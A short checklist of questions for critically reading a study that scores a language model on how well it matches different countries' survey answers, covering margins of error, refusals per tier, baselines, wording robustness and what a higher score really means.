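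- How many sensitive questions were there? If scores on individual questions have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of 29 questions has a margin of error of about 0.07 either way.
- Did the harmless questions have the same format and a similar spread of human answers?
- Did people in that country answer these questions, and how long ago? If the survey team left a question out, what did the researchers use instead?
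- How many questions did the model refuse in each tier, and could those refusals account for the gap?
- What would guessing have scored, and what would the average of other countries' answers have scored?
- Does the gap remain with a second score, with other wordings and in English?
- Does the headline figure average over tiers, countries or groups that the researchers could have reported separately?
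- Would a higher score be an improvement on every question? If the test covers violence against wives, the answer depends on whether the model was predicting what people think or giving its own view.
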